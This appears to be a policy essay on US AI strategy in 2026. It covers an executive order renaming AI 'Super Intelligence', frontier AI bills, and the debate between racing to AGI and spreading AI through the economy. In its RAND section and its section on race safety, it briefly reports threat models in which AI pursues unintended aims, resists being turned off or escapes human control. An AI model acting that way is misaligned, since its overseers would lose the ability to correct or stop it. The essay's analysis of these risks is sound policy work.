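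The order changes almost nothing in law. It gives Super Intelligence the definition that federal law already gives artificial intelligence: a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals set by people. The executive branch therefore now uses the field's strongest term for all AI, even spam filters. An official who writes that her agency "has deployed SI" may mean only that it has a chatbot.

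Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep the term "AI", according to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley (2026). The firm expects problems mostly when documents with different terms have to be read together, since new federal solicitations and guidance may use "SI" while state laws, industry standards and companies' compliance programs still use "AI". Dickey makes a similar point in *AI by any other name?* for corporate privacy lawyers, who now have to manage two vocabularies that often, but not always, refer to the same systems.

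The order could still matter more later. It gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to propose a definition of Super Intelligence for Congress to enact, along with any changes to the existing definition of AI. Congress uses the term "AI" in the laws behind federal AI research and the government's voluntary technical standards. If Kratsios proposed the existing definition under the new name, only the term in those laws would need to change. But if he proposed a definition that required superhuman ability, and Congress put it into those laws, much of the AI now in use might fall outside them.

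The 60 days ended on November 28. No proposal appears to have become public by early December, though Kratsios could have met the deadline without publishing anything.

Agencies have complied unevenly. Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that officials mostly used the new term but that several agencies mixed it with "AI". The State Department's page on Pax Silica, its AI supply chain program, calls it a "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. The Energy Department announced Genesis Mission awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", but half of the 12 Office of Science projects it listed had "AI" in their names.

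The order can't bind anyone outside the executive branch. Governor Gavin Newsom of California told his state's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicted that Congress would use "SI" only for a frontier language model close to "the high bar of super intelligence", which is roughly how the term was used before September. Trump has called people who still say "artificial intelligence" "the enemy". Some of his allies in business were more willing to adopt the new term, and Elon Musk said he would rename his AI company from SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI.

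### The company accord and the talks with China

The leading AI companies signed an accord at the White House on the day of the order. Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, treats the accord as separate from the order, and Leong (2026), in *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*, describes it as a voluntary framework for self-regulation. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vice President JD Vance said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

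The accord and the executive order are easy to confuse. Stanciuc reports that the pages Trump posted online carried his signature and those of six technology leaders: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk and Huang. These signatures were presumably on the accord, since company executives don't sign executive orders.

Four days before the signing, the White House had published the results of Trump's summit with Xi Jinping. The two governments agreed to a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, which was to meet by November, and to a communication channel for serious incidents. The White House said China had also agreed to use the new name. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people compared the channel to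 the Cold War "red telephone", but that nobody had said what would count as an incident or what either side would have to tell the other.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026), but he gave no details.

None of this amounts to an agreement to slow down, and Trump has not wanted one. "Whoever wins Super Intelligence wins", he said while presenting a new government website, adding that there would probably be no second place. Hendrix connects the remark to the Action Plan's goal of dominance, but it goes further than that. Although the official meaning of "Super Intelligence" is broad enough to include spam filters, Trump was describing a contest with one winner and no second place, which is the core of the AGI framing. In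 August 2025, a little over a year before the remark, his AI advisers had dismissed a similar idea, that one leader would soon pull away from the rest.

Trump's administration has acted more cautiously than his slogans suggest. The White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), was mainly about securing computer systems against attack and protecting American technology from theft. It also provided for classified tests of AI models. In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). By December the Force had told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors before the end of the year. According to Hashim and colleagues,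 the government was already effectively approving frontier models before release. On December 4, Trump conceded that the technology "might be too super" at times and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

### The dispute over pacing

Amodei, who had signed the accord, wanted Congress to go much further. He had called for a slowdown in September, with support from Sam Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In November he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines legislation that would require frontier companies to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside their laboratories. The government could block training it judged too risky. He opposes a general pause, but he proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor.

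The 90-day wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement. As an invented example, suppose a company needs nine months to build each new generation of models. The wait would stretch the cycle to 12 months, which is tolerable. If AI then took over most of the research and cut the build time to one month, the same wait would stretch the cycle to four months, and progress would run at a quarter of the speed it would without the rule. The rule would slow progress most when AI was speeding up research the most, and nobody would have to decide whether a model counted as AGI.

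Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests, for example through rules that only big companies can afford to follow. The charge has some force against the testing requirements, because Anthropic can pay for outside tests and make room for evaluators far more easily than a start-up can. It is weaker against the wait. Amodei could reasonably expect Anthropic to have the strongest model, and the company with the strongest model would give up the most by waiting to use it to build the next one, while its rivals would get time to catch up.

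By early December there were three serious bills in Congress on frontier AI, which Hashim and colleagues compare. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to have advanced models evaluated. Each would also let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a license before a company could release an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of three proposals and has no binding federal safety standards. Both would rely on independent organizations for testing. The third, the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models even before internal use. It would also make developers liable when their models harm other people through actions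 nobody intended. Because Maloy is a Republican, the draft was the only one of the three with backing from both parties.

SAFE is also the only one that deals directly with the pace of AI development. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, or what goes into developing them. The center could also require "meaningful human oversight", which Hashim thinks would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

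None of these proposals depends on AGI. MONITOR and FRONTIER apply to advanced models based on whether a particular model is dangerous. SAFE does too, but it also addresses AI doing AI research, which is one of Amodei's concerns. The proposal closest to the AGI framing comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who want to stop the race. In September 2026 they proposed a ban on superintelligence and a new Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Such a ban needs a definition that distinguishes a superintelligence from a very good model. The executive branch, which now calls all of its AI software Super Intelligence, would have to enforce it.

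The SAFE AI Act would give the commerce secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately. Most of its other measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, in mid-2028 at the earliest.

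## The case that the first country to reach AGI gains lasting dominance

People who want the United States to reach AGI first usually make some version of this argument:

1. AI will soon be able to do most intellectual work.
2. AI that can do most intellectual work can also do AI research, so AI will start to improve much faster.
3. At that speed, a lead of a few months becomes a large gap in capability.
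4. The leader can turn the gap into military and economic power before its rivals close it.
5. Reaching AGI first therefore matters more than the other national aims that compete with it for money and attention.

The fullest version of this argument is "Situational Awareness", a book-length series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, after leaving OpenAI. He expected AGI as early as 2027. Kannegieter (2024) objected in Lawfare that this date depended on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Two years later, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that "powerful AI" was likely if models kept improving with more computing power for only another year or two. His definition of powerful AI is stricter than most definitions of AGI. It requires a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run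 as millions of copies.

### How a few months become a large gap

In the chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner estimates that human researchers make AI algorithms a little over three times as efficient each year, or 100,000 times as efficient over ten years. Once AI can do the research, he expects a leading company to run the equivalent of 100 million researchers day and night, soon at many times human speed. He guesses that progress would then be ten times as fast, so ten years of gains would take one.

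If a rival is six months behind and progress continues at the human pace, the leader's algorithms are about 1.8 times as efficient as the rival's, and the rival can make up the difference by buying more chips. At ten times that pace, the leader's algorithms would be about 300 times as efficient, and nobody can buy 300 times as many chips.

The leader is now far more capable than its rival, but still only six months ahead. If the rival goes through the same acceleration six months later, and progress then levels off for both, the rival catches up. The advantage lasts only if the leader uses those six months to stop the rival or dictate terms to it, or if the lead lengthens. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei worries that self-improvement would lengthen the lead into a "runaway advantage".

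Aschenbrenner agrees that limited computing power is the most important obstacle to the acceleration. Researchers need it to test their ideas, and his 100 million AI researchers would have no more computing power for experiments than the few hundred people they replaced. He answers that they would use it more efficiently. Colleagues at AI companies told him that most projects could get by with a third to a tenth of the computing power if people avoided simple bugs and ran only the most informative experiments. He also reports that a friend, James Bradbury, asked why the tens of thousands of academics in the field don't contribute more to the leading companies' progress if more researchers speed things up so much. One likely reason is that academics don't have the companies' computing power, which leads back to the original objection.

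Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* examines whether better software alone could drive the acceleration, in which case it wouldn't have to wait for new chip factories. The tenfold figure is still a guess. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that AI was doing 90% of the programming behind Anthropic's products, but Aschenbrenner himself points out that once AI has automated most of a job, the people doing the rest become the bottleneck.

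*The Free World Must Prevail* uses the 1991 Gulf War as its main example of how technological capability becomes power. By its account, the American-led coalition faced an Iraqi army of about its own size and beat it on the ground in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks while Iraq lost 3,000 or more. The paper attributes this to a 20- to 30-year lead in military technology. It argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, because AI scientists would get through decades of weapons research in that time. It even predicts that the leader would be able to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they could be used, by finding submarines with better sensors and sabotaging launchers with tiny drones. The Gulf War is poor evidence for this last claim because Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

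### What fails if a premise fails

If AGI is decades away, chips bought for a crash program today would be obsolete long before anyone builds it. The long-term drawbacks of chip controls would also matter more.

AGI could arrive soon without speeding up research much. It would still be enormously valuable, but a six-month lead would stay small, and most of the benefit would go to whoever used AGI best. The application-focused camp would then have the better strategy, even though AGI had arrived as soon as predicted.

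The argument also fails if a rival can steal the leader's model weights, because AI could then improve explosively without giving anyone a lead. Racing would be self-defeating, since the sooner American companies reached AGI, the sooner China would have it too. But the case for securing the laboratories would be stronger.

If nuclear weapons still deter, the leading country could become far richer and better armed than any other and still be unable to impose its will on a nuclear power. It would have good economic reasons to want AGI, but AGI wouldn't give it lasting dominance.

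The argument holds only if all of its premises are true. If each of the first four had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be only about 24%. Defenders can reply that a one-in-four chance of permanent defeat is worth spending a lot of money to avoid. That is true, but people insure against many risks, and the fifth step goes beyond insurance by putting AGI ahead of other aims.

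The list also leaves out two assumptions: that the winner can control its AI, and that the losers will let it win.

### Who should build AGI, and what the lead is for

Aschenbrenner expects the government to take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028. In *The Project* he describes the leading laboratories merging more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers moving to a secure site, and Congress appropriating trillions of dollars for chips and power. He doubts that a start-up could keep out Chinese spies, and he doesn't want a chief executive to command what he thinks will be the most powerful weapon ever built. He presents this as a prediction, though he also calls it the only sane option. By early December 2026 no such project existed.

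Amodei runs one of the companies that would have to merge. He would leave development in private hands, with government-backed testing. However, he lists AI companies among the groups that might abuse powerful AI, which he admits is "somewhat awkward" for him to say. He proposed his "entente" strategy in an October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*. *The Hopium Wars*, a critique by the physicist Max Tegmark, quotes the strategy as having a coalition of democracies seek "a clear advantage (even just a temporary one)". The coalition would secure its supply chain, keep chips from its adversaries and build up military superiority. It would also offer to share AI's benefits with countries that joined, until even its adversaries were better off accepting the offer than competing.

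By 2026 he was putting more emphasis on limits, writing that democracies should use AI for national defense in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". This rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. Aschenbrenner worries about dictators too, but he mostly trusts the existing chain of command, courts and constitution to prevent abuse at home.

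The Special Competitive Studies Project treats AGI more as the successor to electrification than as a superweapon. In a January 2025 memo, it proposed several national programs at once, arguing that more than one would be affordable because AGI is "not a pure hardware game." A six-month committee reporting to the president would start the programs, as a 1940 body did for radar and the atomic bomb. The National Security Council would prepare options to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that others had weaponized against the United States. The memo never argues that AGI would improve itself, so it gives no clear reason why being first would secure dominance for a century, and the countries that gained most from electricity were the ones that used it well.

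*Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Alexandr Wang and Eric Schmidt, accepts that superintelligence could bring dominance but concludes that rivals would act to stop anyone from getting it. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project had asked for "Manhattan-styled programs" two months before the paper, but the three reject an AGI Manhattan Project. They argue that China would notice a program that big and try to sabotage it before it succeeded.

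They propose to rely on that threat instead, and call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. As Hatz summarizes it, each side would know that the other could attack its critical AI infrastructure, which could deter both from pursuing superintelligence alone. The attacks would start with spying and quiet sabotage of training runs and could escalate to bombing data centers, so the three suggest building data centers far from cities. The rest of their strategy is to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors and to use AI to make the United States more competitive.

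Deterring a rival from seeking dominance through AGI would be harder than deterring a nuclear attack. A missile launch is hard to mistake for anything else, but a government would have to guess whether a rival's training run was a bid for dominance or an attempt to build a commercial product such as an office assistant. If AI progress accelerated through software alone, on chips the rival already owned, the government might see nothing new until it was too late.

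### Chips, laboratories, power and intelligence

Amodei thinks refusing to sell China chips and chipmaking tools may be the single most important thing the United States can do. China is several years behind in mass-producing frontier chips, and he expects the critical period to fall within those years. He compares such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and then boasting that Boeing made the casings.

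Aschenbrenner supports the controls but was less sure in 2024 that they would be enough. He thought China could already make chips good enough for AI, at perhaps two or three times the cost for the same performance, and could build power plants much faster than the United States. The Special Competitive Studies Project put China's electricity generation in 2022 at about twice America's. It wants a national infrastructure bank to support AGI projects with cheap loans, loan guarantees and equity. Aschenbrenner wants faster permits for power and insists that the largest clusters be in the United States, not in "dictatorships that offer easy money". The administration's later push to sell AI systems abroad is harder to reconcile with his position on where clusters should be.

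Aschenbrenner worries most about theft. He thinks American algorithms could soon be worth as much as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger, and that someone could explain the important ones in an hour's phone call. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) goes further and describes every frontier laboratory as "almost certainly CCP-penetrated" (CCP stands for the Chinese Communist Party). Aschenbrenner would vet researchers heavily, monitor them constantly and have them work in sealed rooms like those intelligence agencies use. But Toby Ord, one of the scholars Hatz reviews, points out that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, and he expects that key ideas would leak even from an AI program as secure as Los Alamos, leaving rivals close behind.

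The government would also need to know what its rivals were doing. A Hoover Institution (2024) paper calls Americans too complacent about their lead and warns of a "world-changing surprise" from enemies using AI. Good intelligence on rivals would matter just as much to a country that was ahead, because it would need to know the size of its lead before it could risk slowing down for safety.

### RAND's five problems

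Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND published a paper in February 2025 on five hard national security problems that AGI would create. Mitre presented them to a Senate subcommittee the next month. Its chairman was Mike Rounds, who introduced his bill for a Pentagon AGI committee four months later. These are the problems as Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, described them:

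- AGI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon". His example is a cyberattack so effective that the victim can't strike back with one of its own.
- It might shift the balance of power more broadly as armed forces adopt it, for instance by making it easier to find hidden forces, or by favoring large numbers of weapons over a few precise ones.
- It might act as a "malicious mentor" and explain to people without expertise, step by step, how to make dangerous weapons.
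- It might become an actor in its own right, pursuing aims its makers didn't intend and resisting attempts to turn it off.
- The pursuit of AGI might itself cause instability, because governments could misjudge how close a rival was and act on the mistake.

Only the possibility of a wonder weapon gives a straightforward reason to reach AGI first. On the broader shift in power, Mitre says military history suggests that adopting a technology matters more than inventing it, which is the application-focused camp's position. He cites Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who worked on the diffusion rule. Reaching AGI first would not allow the United States to stop it from teaching amateurs to make weapons or from escaping control, and a faster race would probably increase instability. In a talk summarized in NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*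 (2025), Mitre warned that progress on one of these problems could make another worse.

He therefore wants the government to prepare whether or not anyone wins. He asked the senators what the government would do if a company announced a model that could do the work of a million top programmers. RAND has been running "Day After AGI" exercises on such questions, in which players act as the president's most senior security advisers and recommend a response. Mitre and Predd add in *On the Geopolitics of AGI* that increasingly advanced AI will transform economies and militaries whether or not a company ever crosses an AGI threshold, which might be impossible to identify.

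### Would a race invite an attack?

If the first country to reach AGI will permanently dominate the others, a country that is about to lose the race has a strong reason to attack first. The race therefore becomes more dangerous as the case for racing gets stronger. Aschenbrenner concedes this, and expects "tremendous" incentives for first strikes, including attempts to disable the other side's computing clusters before it gets too far ahead.

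Several security scholars took up the problem in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. James Fearon thinks the fear of domination is exaggerated. An attacker would have to destroy nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, without ever being able to rehearse it, while the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and keep its systems off the internet. If he is right, the country in second place doesn't need to strike, because its nuclear weapons will still protect it. But Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe. A Chinese leader who found Aschenbrenner more convincing than Fearon might attack anyway.

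Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States build a lead so big that China gives up. Once it was clearly going to win, the United States would offer to leave China alone and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if China accepted limits on its own AI. But China would learn that it was losing before the United States had the defenses to make an attack pointless, and China would be most tempted to attack during that period.

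He says the United States handled nuclear weapons this way, but the history is less encouraging. In 1946, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan for international control of nuclear technology. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other.

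Mueller considers other ways to prevent an attack. A country can protect or hide its AGI facilities, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rival by being open or sharing technology. Threats work badly against covert sabotage, since the victim may not know whom to punish. Sarah Kreps argues that the long, uncertain period before AGI is the most dangerous, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Her argument only partly supports Aschenbrenner's position, because his race would be fast but secret.

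### Would a race make AI less safe?

Miles Brundage, another contributor, says competition already leads AI companies to cut corners on safety and security, and that the consequences will get worse as AI becomes more capable. Tegmark's more basic objection is that if the United States and China race to AGI, "the only winners will be machines", because neither side will be able to control what it builds. Amodei, who takes the risk seriously, replies that theory alone can't show that AI will turn on people, or even that it probably will. Aschenbrenner says the risks can be managed, but not by improvising.

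Both men think a lead helps with safety. Aschenbrenner argues that with a two-year lead, the United States could stop for six months in the middle of the acceleration to check that its AI was under control, whereas with a two-month lead it would race through. He thinks a treaty to slow down is fanciful, since either side could gain a decisive edge by cheating. His argument gets partial support from a model by Stafford and colleagues, also in Hatz's review, in which races between closely matched rivals are especially dangerous. In the same model, safety work can backfire by encouraging developers to release immature systems sooner.

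Even if China were far behind, no American company could stop for six months without losing its place to a domestic rival, because the companies overtake one another so quickly. Aschenbrenner would solve this by merging them. Amodei's proposed waiting period would keep them separate but apply to all of them.

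## The case that national power comes from using AI widely

Jeffrey Ding, whose work supplies most of the application-focused camp's theory, argues that past industrial revolutions favored the countries that used new technology most widely, whether or not they had invented it. He makes this case in *The Innovation Fallacy* (2024), an essay adapted from his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. The argument for reaching AGI first depends on the idea that a country becomes powerful by inventing things before its rivals do. Ding thinks Beijing and Washington are both making this mistake. Xi Jinping said in 2018 that "disruptive technological innovation" could change history, and Chinese commentators took this to mean that the pioneers of the next revolution would win it.

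He made this argument before most people in Washington had a view on AGI. Stanford HAI's *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race* described it in January 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and he presented it to the Senate Intelligence Committee in 2023.

### Why the inventor need not win

The theory covers only general-purpose technologies, which excludes many important inventions. In an interview with EIG (2024), a Washington think tank, Ding gave the example of the electric vehicle, which is used only for transportation. A country that dominates a product like that can start earning from it quickly. The benefits of electricity took much longer to arrive, because almost every industry had to reorganize around it. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with one big electric motor. The large gains came after they gave each machine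 its own motor and could rearrange the building to suit the work.

The country that invents a technology can lose its advantage during that delay. While thousands of firms work out how to use the technology, foreigners read the patents, buy the machines and hire the people who built them. Ding says the earlier industrial revolutions showed that no country can monopolize a foundational innovation. By the time the big gains arrive, several countries have the technology, and the main difference between them is how many of their firms can use it.

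That depends on engineers, and Ding cares more about how many competent ones a country has than about how brilliant the best ones are. A great inventor can design a machine tool but can't install it in every brewery and brickworks, so each industry needs its own people who understand both the technology and the trade. Those people also need common standards and a common technical language, so that a solution in one industry is useful in the next. A summary of Ding's work for investors by UBS, the Swiss bank, calls the education and training this requires "skill infrastructure."

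The argument links AI use to national power through productivity, which Ding, in a conversation with ChinaTalk, treats as central to the strength of great powers. If two economies start out equal and one raises its productivity by an extra percentage point a year, it will be almost 50% more productive than the other after 40 years, even without a breakthrough that the other lacks. It can then afford a bigger army, more research and more generous terms for its allies.

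### Britain, the United States and Japan

Ding sides with economic historians who give iron machinery, which spread through many industries, more credit than cotton for Britain's rise between about 1780 and 1840. In the usual account, the spinning jenny and other machines set off a textile boom that made Britain the world's most productive economy. In ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Ding instead describes a "gradual, protracted diffusion" of machine-making that let Britain industrialize faster than the Netherlands or France. Britain's rivals were better at training expert scientists and engineers, but Britain's mechanics' institutes and places like the Manchester College of Arts and Sciences taught applied mechanics to many more people.

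Britain was ahead in both inventing the machines and using them, though, so we can't tell from its success which mattered more.

The United States between about 1870 and 1914 is a better test. Ding says American firms used machine tools, which make interchangeable parts, in almost every branch of industry, though they did not make the world's most sophisticated machinery. By 1907 American factories had more than twice as much installed horsepower per worker as British or German ones. Land-grant colleges and technical institutes trained many mechanical engineers. Manufacturers also standardized screw threads, which made it easier to repair machines far from the factories that built them.

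Chemistry followed the same pattern. Germany had the leading chemists, but American universities developed chemical engineering as a profession, with shared methods that worked in glassmaking, food processing, ceramics, metallurgy and oil refining. An American chemical engineer might therefore be more useful to a glassworks than a German dye chemist who knew far more chemistry.

Ding's third case is the computer. In the 1980s Japan was so strong in memory chips and consumer electronics that many Americans expected it to overtake them. It didn't, and UBS reports that Ding attributes this to the United States being better at spreading computing through its economy. This case is the weakest evidence of the three. Japan's property and stock markets crashed at the start of the 1990s, and its workforce soon began to shrink, so its economy would have struggled however well its offices used computers.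 The United States had also led in inventing computers, so it is as hard here as in the British case to separate the effects of invention from those of use.

### Objections to the history

Economic historians have another explanation for why some countries mechanized first. Robert Allen, in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009), argues that British wages were high and British coal was cheap, so coal-burning machines that replaced workers were profitable in Britain when they would have lost money in France. Historians have long made a similar argument about the United States, where labor was scarce. If they are right, mechanization may partly explain the supply of engineers, since people train for jobs that exist.

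That would undermine only half of Ding's theory. Wide use could still have made these countries rich, whatever caused them to adopt the machines widely. But his policy advice depends on the other half, that training more people leads to wider use. If firms had no reason to buy the machines, the additional engineers would just be unemployed.

AI might also be too different from the earlier technologies for the comparison to help. Sarma and colleagues describe the view that AGI-level systems could adapt to the organizations that use them, learn on the job and solve their own deployment problems, in which case past rates of adoption would be a poor guide. A model by the researcher Tom Davidson suggests that even partial automation might speed up later adoption. Sarma and colleagues also give reasons to expect delay anyway: regulators have to give approval, someone has to be liable for mistakes,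 and organizations and infrastructure have to change.

Some of these obstacles look much easier for a very capable AI to overcome than others. It could clean up an agency's records and rewrite its old software, perhaps in days, but it could not give itself a security clearance or take legal responsibility for a denied benefit claim. Ding's emphasis on engineers is more vulnerable to this objection than his emphasis on adoption, because a shortage of engineers holds a country back less if its firms can use AI to do the engineering.

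### Ding's program

Most of Ding's September 2025 paper for RAND is about how the United States should carry out "a national strategy for AI diffusion". His recommendations in *The Innovation Fallacy* were the following:

- **Community colleges.** The government would give them more support to train workers who can use AI. This follows most directly from the theory, because it adds competent people at the middle of the skill range instead of at the top.
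- **The CHIPS and Science Act.** Besides subsidizing chip factories, the law has programs to expand training in science and engineering, which Washington would fully implement.
- **Applied technology centers.** These would test equipment and do applied research for companies, filling the gap between a university laboratory and a production line.
- **Field services.** His model is the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a federal program whose specialists help businesses adopt new technology and find new markets.

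The last two are mainly for small and medium-sized firms. A big bank can hire its own AI team, but a machine shop with 40 employees probably can't, and its owner may not know which of the shop's problems AI could solve. A visiting specialist could explain that AI would help with quoting prices but not with setting up the lathes. CSIS's *U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* adds that Ding wants more places that train AI engineers and more partnerships between government and business.

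He thinks the United States is better placed than China to spread AI through its economy, and should concentrate on "running fast" rather than rely on keeping technology from China. He considers it unfeasible to cut China off from AI, and he criticizes both chip controls and visa denials for Chinese graduate students. In an early 2026 interview with the South China Morning Post, reposted by climateerinvest (2026), he called the Trump administration's AI policies "counterproductive".

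Ding doesn't oppose research spending, which he thinks helps adoption indirectly, but he objects to Washington prescribing more of it for every strategic technology, whatever the problem. He doesn't estimate how much his own measures would raise adoption, or how long they would take. A community college needs a few years to design a course and graduate its first students, and the models they trained on will be several generations old by then. His measures make the most sense if he is right that the competition will last for decades.

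CSIS's *It's Time for AI Policy to Get Serious* calls for the government to support AI adoption more boldly while it continues to expand the supply of chips, data centers and models. It warns that the rest of the economy may not produce enough "pull" to use that supply. An official who agreed would want to fund both of the $10 billion proposals, so the paper is little help if she can afford only one.

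### People who doubt that AGI is near

Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn agree with Ding about adoption, but their case also relies on the claim that AGI probably isn't imminent. In *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* (2025), they argue that the United States should stop planning around AGI. They wrote in the weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5, which they saw as more of a normal advance than a breakthrough. They said the best models still reasoned shallowly, lacked long-term memory and made things up, much as they had in 2022. Because models were changing so fast, this assessment was the part of the essay most likely to become outdated.

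Horowitz and Kahn's historical argument doesn't depend on the state of the models. Nikolaus Otto, a German engineer, built the modern combustion engine in 1876, but the most prominent early leader in cars was Ford, an American company whose great innovations were in production. Germany's head start didn't stop companies in many other countries from making fortunes from cars. Horowitz and Kahn expect AI to develop in a similar way, through a long series of improvements by many different people. Someone who expects recursive self-improvement will reply that AI, unlike an engine, will be able to design better versions of itself.

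They want the government to start with its own agencies. Public employees would learn to use AI, both in general and for their particular jobs, and would also learn about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too much. Agencies would modernize their computers and data, which are in poor shape after decades of separate systems. The two expect this to take billions of dollars in procurement over a few years, much of it at the Pentagon. The uses they have in mind are mundane, such as predicting when equipment will need repair, managing supplies and handling purchasing paperwork. They also want a government-backed consortium, the National AI Research Resource, to give university researchers more computing resources.

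They argue that companies would benefit from the government's example because so many private AI projects fail. They cite estimates that more than 80% of AI projects don't deliver results and that 88% of pilots never reach production. Such surveys count failure in different ways, and a company that tries ten cheap pilots and keeps one may be doing well. Still, if the numbers are roughly right, buying AI is much easier than getting any use from it, and an agency that rushed could waste a lot of money.

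Their conclusion is milder than their title. They call AGI a "myth", but they object to pursuing it only if doing so takes resources from near-term adoption. They don't want officials to stop thinking about AGI, and they point out that money for research and electricity will help with both AGI and ordinary AI.

Eric Schmidt's doubts were more surprising, because his Special Competitive Studies Project had wanted a national effort to win AGI in January 2025. Later that year he wrote in the Wall Street Journal that AI systems as good as the world's top scientists would probably arrive by the end of the decade. In August he and Selina Xu wrote in the New York Times that it was "uncertain how soon" anyone could achieve AGI, and that science had "yet to find a clear path" to it. They worried that Silicon Valley's fixation on AGI was alienating the public and causing the country to miss uses for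 the AI it already had. Programmable Mutter compared the two articles and read the Times article as a sign that the Washington consensus Schmidt had helped to build was falling apart.

Schmidt and Xu also warned that the United States could fall behind China, which they said was more interested in using AI than in surpassing human intelligence. Georgetown's CSET agreed that the American focus on language models was distracting companies from practical applications, but replied that China was also pursuing AGI. Some leading Chinese scientists think that AI built into robots and other machines is the most likely route to AGI. If they are right, a program to put AI in factories might also be a way of pursuing AGI.

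### People for whom the date hardly matters

Horowitz and Kahn would have to rethink part of their argument if AGI arrived next year. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would have to rethink much less of the argument in their essay "AI as Normal Technology". In their guide to AI as Normal Technology, they found it "strange" that disappointment with GPT-5 had brought them new supporters, and suggested that anyone persuaded by it might not have understood the thesis. If one product can change someone's mind about the future of AI, they wrote, that person's evidence can't have been very good.

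Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into invention, innovation and diffusion. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review one another's work, gives an example from law. Building a better language model is invention, turning it into a better legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt the tool in large numbers is diffusion. In Narayanan and Kapoor's view, most generative AI advances so far have been inventions.

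Benchmarks mostly measure the first stage, invention. In his *AI as Normal Technology* slides for the World Bank, Narayanan stresses the "big gap between models and products" and says that evaluating a model doesn't reveal whether a product built on it is useful. A model could pass every US bar exam and still be a bad purchase for a law firm if, for example, checking its citations took longer than finding them without it. To Narayanan and Kapoor, AGI would be one more invention with the same stages ahead of it, so they don't regard it as a milestone.

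In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens argues that Narayanan and Kapoor show AI's effects will arrive gradually but are wrong to infer from this that AI resembles past technologies, because something can spread slowly and still be unlike anything before it. The critic thinks some of their policy conclusions may be right anyway, partly because AI isn't normal and the United States therefore can't safely slow its defenses while adversaries improve their attacks.

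The Center for a New American Security published two commentaries in July 2025 that also set aside the question of when AGI will arrive. *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025) objects to comparisons with the Manhattan Project and the moon landing, because those projects had a clear end and AI does not. The goal it proposes is for AI's benefits to reach "classrooms, battlefields, factories, and start-ups alike".

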